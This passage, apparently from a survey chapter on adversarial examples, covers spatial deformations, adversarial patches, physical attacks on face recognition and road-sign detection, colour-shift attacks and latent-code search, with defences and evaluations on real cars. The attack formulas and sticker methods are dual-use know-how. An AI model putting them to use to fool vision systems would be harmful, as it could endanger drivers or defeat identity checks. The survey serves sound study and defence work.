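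Worst-of-10 training offers a much better trade-off than the norm-bounded defences to which Goodfellow applied his break-even formula. On ImageNet, it slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images, to 76.1%, so it is worth using however rare attackers are. On CIFAR-10, training on the same range of transformations as the attacker used lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 1.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by 66.4 points. The defence is then worth using if attackers supply more than about 2% of inputs, and probably below that too, because it also helps with rotations that occur without an attacker.

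The protection depended on how the attack filled the corners of the image, a detail separate from the rotation itself. A CIFAR-10 model trained on random transformations with black corners scored 59.9% under a grid search with black corners, but 40.6% when the attack filled the corners with a reflection of the image. Training with both kinds of filling brought the scores closer together, at 57.0% and 52.6%, but an attacker could presumably find a third way to fill the corners.

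### Bending an image

Xiao and colleagues gave the attacker far more freedom. Their attack assigns every pixel of the new image a displacement, (Δu, Δv), which points to the place in the original from which the pixel takes its value. Together, the displacements form a flow field, which for a CIFAR-10 image contains 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 numbers, compared with three for a rotation and a shift.

An arrow usually points between pixels, so the attack uses bilinear interpolation. The new value is an average of the four surrounding pixels, and nearer ones count for more:

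$$x'_i = \sum_{q \in N} x_q\,(1-|u-u_q|)\,(1-|v-v_q|),$$

where (u, v) is the place the arrow points to, N is the set of four surrounding pixels, and (u_q, v_q) is the position of pixel q. Suppose an arrow points to a place exactly on a row of pixels, 0.3 of the way from a pixel with value 0.2 to one with value 0.8. The new value is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. Because this value changes smoothly as the arrow moves, the attacker can compute a gradient for every arrow.

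If the arrows could point anywhere, the attack could scramble the picture. Xiao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for arrows that differ from those of adjacent pixels:

$$L_{\text{flow}} = \sum_{p}\sum_{q \in N(p)} \sqrt{(\Delta u_p-\Delta u_q)^2+(\Delta v_p-\Delta v_q)^2}.$$

Here N(p) is the set of pixels next to p. Two neighbouring arrows of (1, 0) add nothing to the penalty, while (1, 0) beside (0, 0) adds 1. Shifting the whole image by any amount adds no penalty, because all the arrows are equal. A 30° rotation makes every arrow differ from its neighbours by about half a pixel, so the penalty is large.

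The attack looks for the flow field F that minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}}(x,F) + \tau L_{\text{flow}}(F), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; 0\big).$$

Z(x′) contains the network's logits for the deformed image, and t is the wrong label that the attacker wants. The first term is positive as long as some other label scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t has the highest score. After that, only a smoother flow can reduce the total loss. The weight τ, set to 0.05 in the main experiments, controls how much smoothness matters compared with fooling the network.

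The attack produced the chosen wrong label at least 99.95% of the time on three MNIST networks, and 99.56% and 98.84% of the time on two CIFAR-10 networks. It relied entirely on gradients, which had failed in the search over rotations and shifts. This difference fits Engstrom and colleagues' explanation, because a search over 2,048 numbers has many more ways to escape a poor local maximum. The attack also had an easier goal, since it needed only a deformation that worked, not the worst one within fixed limits.

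The penalty discourages large deformations but doesn't forbid them, so an image that is harder to attack can receive a stronger one. This makes success rates near 100% less impressive. The deformations that Xiao and colleagues displayed were small, and the largest movements were mostly near the edges of objects. In one example, they made a network label a photograph of a mountain bike as "goldfish", "Maltese dog" or "tabby cat". Nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike in each case, but its directions differed for each wrong label.

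ADef, another attack from the same period, also deforms an image step by step.

### Deformations against defended networks

Xiao and colleagues tested their deformed images on networks adversarially trained in three ways, each against L∞ perturbations. On MNIST, the deformations succeeded 28% to 50% of the time, while the fast gradient sign method and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which both change pixel values, never exceeded 9%. On CIFAR-10, the deformations succeeded 30% to 49% of the time and the other two attacks 5% to 23%.

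These rates probably understate what an attacker who knew the defence could do. The images seem to come from attacks on the undefended networks, because 5% to 23% is far below the success rate of Mądry and colleagues' own attack on their defended CIFAR-10 network. Tailoring an attack to a defence can matter a lot. Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours restored the correct label for 45% to 80% of the deformed images, but an attack that took this blurring into account succeeded nearly every time.

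Aydin, Sen and colleagues (2021), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift*, found the opposite ranking when they attacked adversarially trained networks directly. The deformation attack fooled a network trained against projected gradient descent 27% of the time, compared with 68% for the attack of Carlini and Wagner. The order was the same for two other kinds of adversarial training. They used their own version of the deformation attack and different networks and settings, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, the 2018 figures aren't enough to conclude that deformations are always the better way to attack a network with L∞ training.

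### How visible the deformations are

In a study by Xiao and colleagues, 93 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw an original photograph next to its deformed version for two seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the deformed version in 47% of 2,740 trials, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell which was more realistic.

Aydin and colleagues showed people similar pairs of images without a time limit and asked whether the second image was the same as the first or slightly distorted. People judged 50.5% of the deformed images to be the same, compared with 87% of the identical ones. The study used only ten photographs, but it suggests that careful viewers notice many of the deformations that people miss in a two-second comparison.

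The questions were also different. A bent bicycle wheel may look perfectly realistic to someone with no reason to doubt the image, but still look wrong beside the original. An attacker who only has to avoid suspicion doesn't need the image to pass that comparison.

### Whether the label survives a rotation

Researchers who give a rotated or shifted image the original's label assume that the change doesn't affect the correct label, as they do for perturbations inside the norm ball. This assumption fails for some rotations. A 6 turned by 180° becomes a 9, so a classifier that ignored orientation completely could not tell the two digits apart.

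Engstrom and colleagues relied on their tight limits to avoid this problem, and a 6 turned by 30° is still far from a 9. But handwriting already slants, and the attacker can choose the most confusing of 775 positions for each digit, so a few digits could become ambiguous. If a rotated 7 became identical to some 1, no classifier could label both correctly. The defended MNIST model labeled 98.5% of the digits correctly at every grid point, so such collisions must be rare, although this doesn't show how people would read the rotated digits.

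For the objects in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, orientation usually has no effect on the label, but it can affect the correct answer when a model has to do more than name an object. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, studied models that answer written questions about images. Rotating an image can change the correct answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?", but not to whether there is an elephant in the room. They used a language model to sort the questions of one benchmark into these two groups, then rotated the images through a full circle in steps of 30°. The models' answers changed more often for questions about direction, as they should, but a considerable number also changed for questions whose correct answer did not depend on rotation.

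### Small shifts and modern networks

Convolutional networks fail on shifted images partly because they reduce the resolution of the image as they process it. Shifts should otherwise be the easier problem, because the networks apply the same filters at every position. Suppose a layer keeps the largest value from each block of two by two pixels. A one-pixel shift changes which pixels share a block and can change the layer's output considerably, while a two-pixel shift restores the original groups. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) found this periodic pattern of errors in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, even after changes that made it much less sensitive to shifts overall.

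The problem has been known since the first spatial attacks. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reported that a single imperceptible change, applied to every image, fooled the networks of the time 30% of the time. One of its tests shrank each photograph and placed it inside a larger frame, a format not used in the networks' training.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, used a more natural test. They cropped a 224-by-224-pixel window from a slightly larger photograph and moved the window, so that one edge lost a strip of the scene and the opposite edge gained one, as when a camera turns slightly. They then checked whether any shift within a given limit changed the model's output.

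| Model | Label never changes, up to 1 pixel | Label never changes, up to 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 69.8% |
| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 94.4% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 84.2% |

DINOv2 and OpenCLIP had trained on enormous collections of images, so scale alone had not solved the problem. Their internal representations were less stable than their predicted labels. When Shifman and Weiss used these representations to find the most similar image among 1,300 others of the same class, a one-pixel shift could change DINOv2's result for 38% of images. The test is demanding because 1,300 images of golf balls include many near-ties.

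Their remedy is to choose the window more carefully. A fixed formula scores every possible smaller window in the image, and the network classifies only the one with the highest score. After a small shift, nearly all the same windows are still available, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives exactly the same input. Even a random filter that doesn't find the object works, as long as it always gives the same window the same score. With a filter that detects large blobs, the share of images whose label stayed the same under every one-pixel shift rose to 98.8% for DINOv2, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

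Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, instead redesigned the vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and compares them with one another. Their version filters out fine detail before each reduction in resolution, so that the result depends less on where the grid falls, and it compares patches in such a way that the result of the comparison shifts with the image. In their test, an attacker could choose the worst of 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the opposite edge. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.0% to 70.9% for an ordinary transformer and from 81.8% to 81.3% for the redesigned one.

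An older method, which picks its sampling grid according to the image's content, also kept all its accuracy (81.3%) under whole-pixel shifts but dropped to 78.2% when the attacker could move the image by half-pixels. The redesigned network scored 81.1% under half-pixel shifts. It was also more robust than the other networks under camera-like shifts, for which its design offers no guarantee. It took 487 hours to train, compared with 69 for the ordinary version, mainly because of the filtering.

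### Rotations and modern networks

Rotations remain harder. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on a fixed set of rotated ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 fell from 80.3% to 67.7%, and the newer ConvNeXt-B fell from 83.8% to 75.4%. The paper's training method, which encourages a network to rely on the same parts of an object before and after a transformation, raised ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated images by 0.7 points and lowered ConvNeXt-B's by 0.2. These rotations were not chosen to fool a particular network, so an attacker could reduce accuracy further. In the 2017 experiments, the ImageNet model's accuracy was 67.9% under random rotations and 45.0% under the worst rotation for each image.

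Larger rotations also disrupt how a network represents the parts of an image. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested how well a simple classifier could mark out objects using DINOv2's internal features. The classifier's score, which measures overlap with the correct outlines, was 0.762 for upright images and 0.760 after a wrap-around shift, but 0.456 after a 90° rotation. Such networks train mostly on upright photographs, so training does little to prepare them for sideways scenes.

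Models that combine vision and language have the same weakness. Rosenfeld and colleagues rotated images by 30° in each direction, enlarging the frame so that nothing was cut off. At least one of the two rotations changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of the images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 16%. Wrap-around shifts of up to 16 pixels changed their answers for 19% and 17% of the images, respectively. Among five smaller models with downloadable weights, rotations changed the answer for 14% to 30% of images, and for several of these models, rotations were the most disruptive change tested. Rotations were particularly disruptive for images of text. One model changed its answer for 26% of scanned documents, compared with 14% of images in a general benchmark.

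Some of the original answers were wrong, so a changed answer is not always a new error. Answers changed most often where a model was already unsure. One of the smaller models answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those where no visual change altered its answer. Some questions concerned direction, though a 30° tilt should seldom change the correct answer even to those. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now several generations old, and the rates for current models may well be lower.

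## Adversarial patches and physical objects

Rotating or bending a photograph means editing the image file, but someone who wants to fool a camera can usually change only the scene in front of the lens, where distance, angle and light vary. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) proposed that the attacker stop trying to hide the change. Their attacker prints a patch in any colours and puts it somewhere in view, leaving the rest of the scene alone.

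### One patch for any scene

Unlike an attacker in the norm-bounded game, a patch attacker computes the patch p before knowing which scenes it will appear in. Let A(p, x, l, t) be the image x with the patch pasted in at position l, after a rotation and change of size t. The attacker picks a target label ŷ, such as "toaster", and looks for the patch that makes this label most probable on average:

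$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim L}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

Averaging over images x makes the patch work in scenes the attacker has never seen. Averaging over positions l means nobody has to place the patch precisely, and averaging over transformations t allows for a camera that is nearer, farther away or tilted. Because of the logarithm, raising the target's probability from 1% to 10% in one scene adds as much to the average as raising it from 10% to 100% in another, so the search concentrates on the placements where the patch does badly.

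Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, made patches both without and with these averages. They first computed a square of visible noise for a single photograph and position, covering about 2% of the image and avoiding the main object. When they let the noise take values outside the range of a real image, the network returned the chosen label for 91% of the combinations they tried, but moving the square by one pixel restored the original label. They then made new squares by averaging over 100 images and random positions, keeping the pixel values within the normal range. These squares produced the chosen label in 74.1% of tests on images not used to compute them.

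Brown and colleagues also required their patch to work when rotated or resized. They tested it on five ImageNet networks, pasting it at random places in 400 test images for each patch size. In one version, they trained and tested the patch on a single network. In another, they trained one patch on all five and averaged its success over them. In the black-box version, they trained the patch on four networks and tested it on the fifth.

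According to Karmon and colleagues, the white-box patch made by Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image to succeed about 90% of the time. A square of that size is nearly a third as wide as the image. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign had to cover about 35% of the image for a similar result.

A picture with a large toaster-like sticker in it arguably does show a toaster, so a network that answers "toaster" may not be making much of a mistake. To check this, Brown and colleagues pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster at the same sizes, which produced that answer far less often than the computed patches did. They reasoned that because ImageNet allows only one correct label per image, a network has to learn which object stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

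Karmon and colleagues questioned this explanation. They used gradients to compute which pixels would have to change to restore the original label. Many of these pixels were outside the patch, and in some images almost all of them were. But gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so they are little help in predicting what would happen if someone covered the whole patch.

For the physical test, Brown and colleagues photographed a banana on a table. VGG16, one of the five networks used to train the patch, labelled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch on the table, VGG16 labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The test was a demonstration and did not measure a success rate. The sticker also had some effect on a phone app whose network was not used in training the patch, but only when the sticker filled much of the picture.

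### Expectation over transformation

Brown and colleagues adapted their method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), who had introduced expectation over transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The idea is to include the camera's effects in the search. Instead of making one image x′ adversarial, the attacker chooses a distribution T of changes that might happen on the way to the network and optimises the average result:

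$$\arg\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'),\,t(x))\big].$$

Here y_t is the target label, and d measures how different the altered and original objects look after the same transformation t. Athalye and colleagues measured d in a colour space designed to match human perception. They included this term because they wanted the altered object to resemble the original. Brown and colleagues dropped it for their basic patch.

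A transformation can be as complicated as photographing a three-dimensional object. In that case, x is the pattern of colours on the object's surface, and t renders the object from a random viewpoint in random light. Once the viewpoint is fixed, each pixel in the picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant. The attacker can therefore backpropagate the gradient from the picture to the surface colours and repeat this for many viewpoints.

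| Test | Answered with the target label | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated transformations | 96.4% | 0.9% |
| 200 textured 3D models, simulated views | 83.4% | 1.1% |
| 3D-printed turtle (target "rifle"), 100 photographs | 82% | 2% |
| 3D-printed baseball (target "espresso"), 100 photographs | 59% | 10% |

The network classified the unaltered turtle and baseball correctly in every photograph. When it labelled the altered turtle as neither "rifle" nor any kind of turtle, it often chose something close to the target, such as "revolver" or "holster". The 3D printer reproduced colours badly, so Athalye and colleagues added random colour errors to T, and the pattern still worked after printing.

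Expectation over transformation gives no guarantee for transformations outside the chosen distribution, and a wider distribution generally requires a larger change to the object. It still undermines defences that rely on random transformations, such as voting over randomly rotated copies of an image, because an attacker can include the defender's transformations in the distribution and look for a change that works under most of them.

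### Eyeglass frames and road signs

Two other groups built physical attacks for particular objects. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) tried to fool face recognition. When they could edit a face digitally, an average change of 1.7 per pixel on the 0–255 scale was enough. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, so a physical attack needed changes much larger than that error. They put these changes on eyeglass frames, which people expect to see on a face.

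They printed patterns for eyeglass frames, at a cost of about $0.22 each, and stuck them to real glasses. The frames covered about 6.5% of the face image. To compute a pattern r that impersonates a target person c_t, they used a set X of photographs of the wearer and minimised

$$\sum_{x\in X} \mathrm{loss}(f(x+r),\,c_t) + \kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r) + \kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r).$$

The sum over photographs makes the pattern work for more than one pose. TV, the total variation, is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. The objective penalises it because a camera captures such edges poorly. NPS is large when the pattern uses colours that the printer can't produce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ set the weights of these two penalties.

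Three of the researchers wore the glasses in a room without outside windows, at a fixed distance from the camera and with neutral expressions. They tested two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Wearers trying only to avoid recognition succeeded in 80% to 100% of the images. The lowest rate was for the one person who had worn glasses in the smaller network's training photographs. The standard frames never worked for him on that network, and he reached 80% only with frames that covered 10% of the image.

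Impersonation was less reliable. It succeeded in every image for two of the six pairs of wearer and target, in about 88% of images for two others, and in about 16% for the last two. When the network accepted only matches above a minimum confidence, the two middle rates fell to 48% and 75% and the two lowest to zero. An access-control system could use such a threshold, but would also turn away some genuine users.

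The research field now called face de-identification uses similar accessories to protect people's privacy. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) traces the wearable methods back to these glasses. Later researchers generated more realistic frames, optimised where to put ordinary decorative stickers, and printed patterns on the face masks that became common during the pandemic. Others modelled the whole face in three dimensions so that the pattern works from more angles.

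Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, chose road signs because cameras see them from constantly changing distances and angles. They photographed real signs under different conditions and added synthetic changes, since simulation alone may miss some physical effects. A mask M confined the perturbation δ to chosen parts of the sign:

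$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\|M\delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\,J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\,y^{*}\big).$$

J is the loss for the target label y*, and T_i moves and tilts the perturbation to match the sign in photograph x_i. The formula still includes an Lp norm, but only as a penalty the attacker can adjust, with no limit ε. To place the mask, the researchers first ran the search over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrated the changes on the most vulnerable areas. They then shaped the stickers to look like graffiti or abstract art.

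They tested a stop sign from 15 positions, at various angles and distances of 5 to 40 feet. Black and white stickers made their first network classify it as "Speed Limit 45" from every position, while stickers shaped like the words "LOVE" and "HATE" succeeded from two thirds of them. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, filming with a phone, and checked every tenth frame. The black and white stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of those frames. New stickers for a second network succeeded in 80% of the fixed positions and 87.5% of the frames.

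Both networks were small classifiers that the researchers had built themselves, and the first was only 91% accurate on ordinary signs. The researchers also cropped every picture to the sign by hand before classifying it, which soon became the main point of dispute. With a more random crop, the share of pictures classified as the target label fell to 70% on the first network and 60% on the second, although at least 90% of the answers were still wrong.

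### Whether a patch is an L0 attack

In a purely digital test, a patch is a special case of an L0 attack because it alters a limited number of pixels by any amount. Karmon and colleagues used a 42-by-42-pixel square in a 299-by-299-pixel image, which replaced 1,764 of 89,401 pixels. A model that resisted every change to 1,764 pixels would also resist this square.

The L0 limit allows far more changes than a patch does. A square of this size fits into the image in 258² = 66,564 positions, but the number of ways to choose 1,764 scattered pixels has more than 3,700 digits. The toaster patch needed roughly 10% of the image's area, and a patch of that size beside a banana leaves the banana visible. Scattered changes well within an L0 limit of 10% can alter what people see, as in the digits that Sharif, Bauer and Reiter edited by hand.

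The patch attacker also has to commit to a design before seeing the scene. Let S(p, x) be 1 if patch p fools the model on image x, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\max_{p}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}[S(p,x)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{p} S(p,x)\big].$$

An attacker who can design a new patch for every image will succeed at least as often as one who uses the best single patch. A test that recomputes the attack for each image can therefore overstate the danger of a printed sticker. But the sticker's designer needs no access to the image and can share the design online for anyone to print.

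An L0 limit also doesn't describe a physical object consistently, because the number of pixels the object fills depends on its distance from the camera. A sticker that covers 10% of a photograph would cover about 2.5% if the camera were twice as far away.

Training against small changes gives little protection against large changes confined to a small area. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) applied the eyeglass attack to a network that recognised ten people. Adversarial training against norm-bounded perturbations left accuracy below 40% under sufficiently strong versions of the attack. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer, did worse, with accuracy below 20% even under fairly weak attacks and often close to zero under strong ones.

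### Moving cameras and whole cars

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that printed attacks would fail against a moving car. They altered pictures of stop signs, printed them on ordinary paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They then ran the photographs through YOLO, a detector, which has to find the objects in a scene as well as label them. For signs altered with an iterative gradient attack, YOLO's detection rate was 45% of its rate for clean signs at 0.5 metres and 96% at 1.5 metres.

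At 1.5 metres, however, YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections to disrupt. The attacks were also not designed to work at several distances. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could build an example that fools a network under most viewing conditions, and the turtle showed that this was possible against a classifier.

The same group next tested the stickered stop signs of Eykholt and colleagues in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, published in October 2017. Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the original photographs and videos, and both detected the stickered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues thought that cropping the images tightly by hand for the classifiers had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector draws its own box around the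 sign, usually a little off-centre, so the stickers' position within the box keeps changing. It also processes the sign's surroundings and works at a higher resolution than the classifiers' 32 by 32 pixels.

They didn't claim that detectors were immune, and two months later three of them, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, fooled both detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Their attack worked with digital images and physical objects, but needed large perturbations. Eykholt and colleagues also reported that an improved version of their stickers worked on YOLO. By the end of 2017, the disagreement had shifted from whether a physical object could fool a detector to whether fooling it would affect a car.

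Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, used simulation to test whether earlier physical attacks would make a self-driving car run a stop sign. They recorded printed stop signs on a real road at distances from 45 metres down to 4, measured how often four detectors found them, and used these rates in a simulated car with tracking, planning and braking. None of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour, although the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues had a success rate of 71.2% on one detector.

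That success rate is misleading because it counts every missed sign, averaged over nine ranges of distance. By the same calculation, the detector missed about 66% of unaltered signs and never found one more than 20 metres away, so the stickers added only about 5 points. Another attack hid the sign well at long range but not near the distance at which the car has to brake. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to brake, and the detector still found the altered sign 90.4% of the time between 15 and 20 metres. When Wang and colleagues redesigned the attacks around the distances at which the car has to react, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

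Tests on real cars also gave mixed results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three published sticker attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed the stickers on two public detectors. The stickers hid the sign in only 2 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector (6.67%). The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% when they transferred attacks between research models. Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign function and worked in all three runs.

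Three of the four cars remembered signs. The researchers showed a car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for a minute and then drove past the spot, and the car still reacted as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability s at each of n independent moments, the two success rates are

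$$P_{\text{hide}} = s^{n}, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-s)^{n}.$$

With s = 0.5 and five such moments, hiding a sign succeeds about 3% of the time and faking one about 97%. Frame-by-frame success rates can't show this difference. But memory doesn't explain which cars were fooled, because the only car fooled by the stickers had a memory for stop signs, while the one without a memory resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' detectors and the public ones probably mattered more.

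The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park, and the researchers tried only to hide signs. The tests do not show whether anyone would do this to a real stop sign. Yan and Yin's 2025 review, *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, still describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible, although the sticker attacks that researchers test on cars are easy to see.

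### Defences that guarantee an answer

Early patch defences tried to clean up the image. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) smooths areas where brightness changes unusually sharply, since computed patches tend to contain many such changes. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can look for a patch that survives it. The method used to design the eyeglass frames already penalised sharp changes, because cameras capture them badly.

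A certified defence proves that no patch up to a stated size can change the network's answer. One way to do this is to use a set of masks chosen so that, wherever such a patch is placed, at least one mask hides it completely. The defender covers the image with one mask, notes the network's answer, and then adds each of the other masks in turn. If the answer never changes, the defender returns it. Suppose the network would label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If the first mask hides the patch, every second mask also gives the correct answer, so the defender returns it. If the first mask misses the patch and the network gives a wrong answer, one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct answer, so the defender rejects the wrong one. PatchCleanser, a defence from 2021, uses double masking of this kind.

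The proof holds however the attacker computes the patch, even with full knowledge of the defence. It works because a patch is contiguous, so a few dozen masks can cover every position of a small square. No practical number of masks could cover every set of scattered pixels. The defender can check the condition for each labelled test image, and the share that passes is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

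With 36 masks, the guarantee requires checking 666 combinations (each mask alone and every pair), and two masks together may hide the object itself. The defender also has to choose the largest patch size in advance, but a sticker fills more of the picture as the camera approaches. A mask designed for one sticker can fail to cover several separate ones, such as those on the stop sign.

Road authorities control what signs look like, so they can also defend against patch attacks by changing the designs. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) proposes signs that a classifier is less likely to mistake for one another when stickers are added. The tests were entirely digital, and the strongest attack placed several stickers on a sign, covering about 5% of the image. Printing errors and camera noise would probably weaken real stickers, so the new signs might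 do better on a road than in the tests. However, drivers would have to learn to read them.

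## Colour changes and images made by generative models

A printed patch leaves most of the scene unchanged. An attacker who controls the whole image can change something that people mostly ignore when they name an object, such as its colour, or generate a new image. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) changed colours in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, which defines a semantic adversarial example as an altered image that people still give the same label as the original but the model labels differently, however large the change.

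### Colour shifts and negatives

Psychologists have found that people sort objects by shape more than by colour. Hosseini and Poovendran therefore looked for a change that would alter an image's colours and keep its shapes. They converted each pixel from red, green and blue to hue, saturation and value. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, from 0 (red) through green and blue back to red at 1. Saturation is the strength of the colour, and value, the largest of the three original numbers, is a rough measure of brightness. The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount δ_H and the saturation by the same amount δ_S:

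$$x_H^{*} = (x_H+\delta_H) \bmod 1,\qquad x_S^{*} = \mathrm{clip}(x_S+\delta_S,\,0,\,1),\qquad x_V^{*} = x_V.$$

Clipping sets saturations below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1. A red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has a hue of 0. Shifting its hue by a third of the colour wheel turns it into the green pixel (0.2, 0.8, 0.2), with the same saturation and value. The largest change in any colour channel is 0.6, about 19 times the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10.

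For each image, the attack tries up to 1,000 random pairs of shifts and stops at the first one that makes the model misclassify the image, so it needs only the model's predictions. It starts with no change in saturation and gradually allows larger changes, because very grey or very vivid images look unnatural.

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under colour shifts |
|---|---|---|
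| Ordinary VGG16 | 93.6% | 5.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model | 87.3% | 8.4% |
| VGG16 trained on colour-shifted images as well | 89.9% | 69.1% |

The first attempt, which changed only the hue, fooled the ordinary model on more than 14% of the images. Adversarial training against small L∞ changes gave almost no protection. Training on random colour shifts helped much more but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points. By Goodfellow's break-even formula, this defence is worth using if more than about 5.5% of inputs come from attackers who all shift colours. Hosseini and Poovendran expected the retrained model to remain vulnerable to other changes that preserve an image's meaning.

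"Semantic Adversarial Examples" reports no test of how people label the colour-shifted images. This matters little for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes differ mainly in shape. It would matter more for ImageNet, which has separate classes for lemons and oranges, because a colour shift could make one look like the other.

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, did include human labels. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) replaced every pixel value X with 1 − X, as in a photographic negative, which changes most pixels in MNIST images by nearly the largest possible amount. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 34.7% for a small convolutional network on MNIST, and from 98.5% to 12.7% for a network on German traffic signs. Ten people who matched traffic-sign images to a chart of the 43 signs were 98.5% accurate on ordinary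 images and 97.3% accurate on negatives.

The CIFAR-10 networks did better on negatives, though the deepest one's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 47.9%. Hosseini and colleagues attributed this to the training images, which show objects such as birds in many colours, whereas all signs of one type look much alike. Adding shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training set reduced accuracy on negatives further, to 12.4%. An attacker has nothing to adjust if the model classifies a negative correctly, but can try many different colour shifts.

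### Searching a generator's latent codes

Colour shifts require someone to think of a harmless property and write a formula for it. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead used a generative adversarial network (GAN) to learn plausible variations from data. A GAN has a generator, which turns a list of random numbers called a latent code into an image, and a second network, which is trained to tell generated images from real ones. Training the two against each other pushes the generator towards images that the second network can't distinguish from real ones.

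Small changes to a latent code tend to produce changes that a person might have made, such as a thicker stroke in a digit. To use this on an existing image x, Zhao and colleagues also trained an inverter I, which estimates the code from which the generator G would produce x. The attack looks for the nearest code whose image changes the classifier's answer:

$$x^{*} = G(z^{*}),\qquad z^{*} = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\ \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x).$$

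The algorithm draws 5,000 random codes close to I(x), decodes them into images and submits the images to the classifier. If no image changes the classifier's answer, the algorithm widens the search slightly and draws again. Once some succeed, it keeps the one whose code is closest to I(x). A version that starts with a wide search and narrows it takes about a quarter of the time. Because neither version needs gradients, Zhao and colleagues could also attack a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees.

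The random forest classified 90.5% of MNIST digits correctly, and the attack moved the codes by 1.24 on average to fool it. For LeNet, a small convolutional network with 98.7% accuracy, the average was 1.61. Zhao and colleagues also trained 80 networks and found that the more accurate ones tended to need larger moves. They suggested using this distance to compare models when no labelled data are available.

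They also applied the search to sentences. In October 2017, Google Translate left out the verb "eating" when it translated "People sitting in a living room eating" into German.

The formula does not require the new image to belong to the original class. In one example, fading the vertical stroke of a 5 made LeNet classify it as a 3, but a 5 without that stroke looks more like a 3. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that large moves can change the class. In a pilot study with 20 digits, 88% of responses judged the images made to fool the random forest to be handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet. Participants were not asked which digit they saw. Hosseini and Poovendran excluded such images from their own definition because the class may have changed.

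This kind of search is still in use. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) describes a version that evolves a population of latent codes until the images generated from them fool the classifier.

### A definition without a starting point

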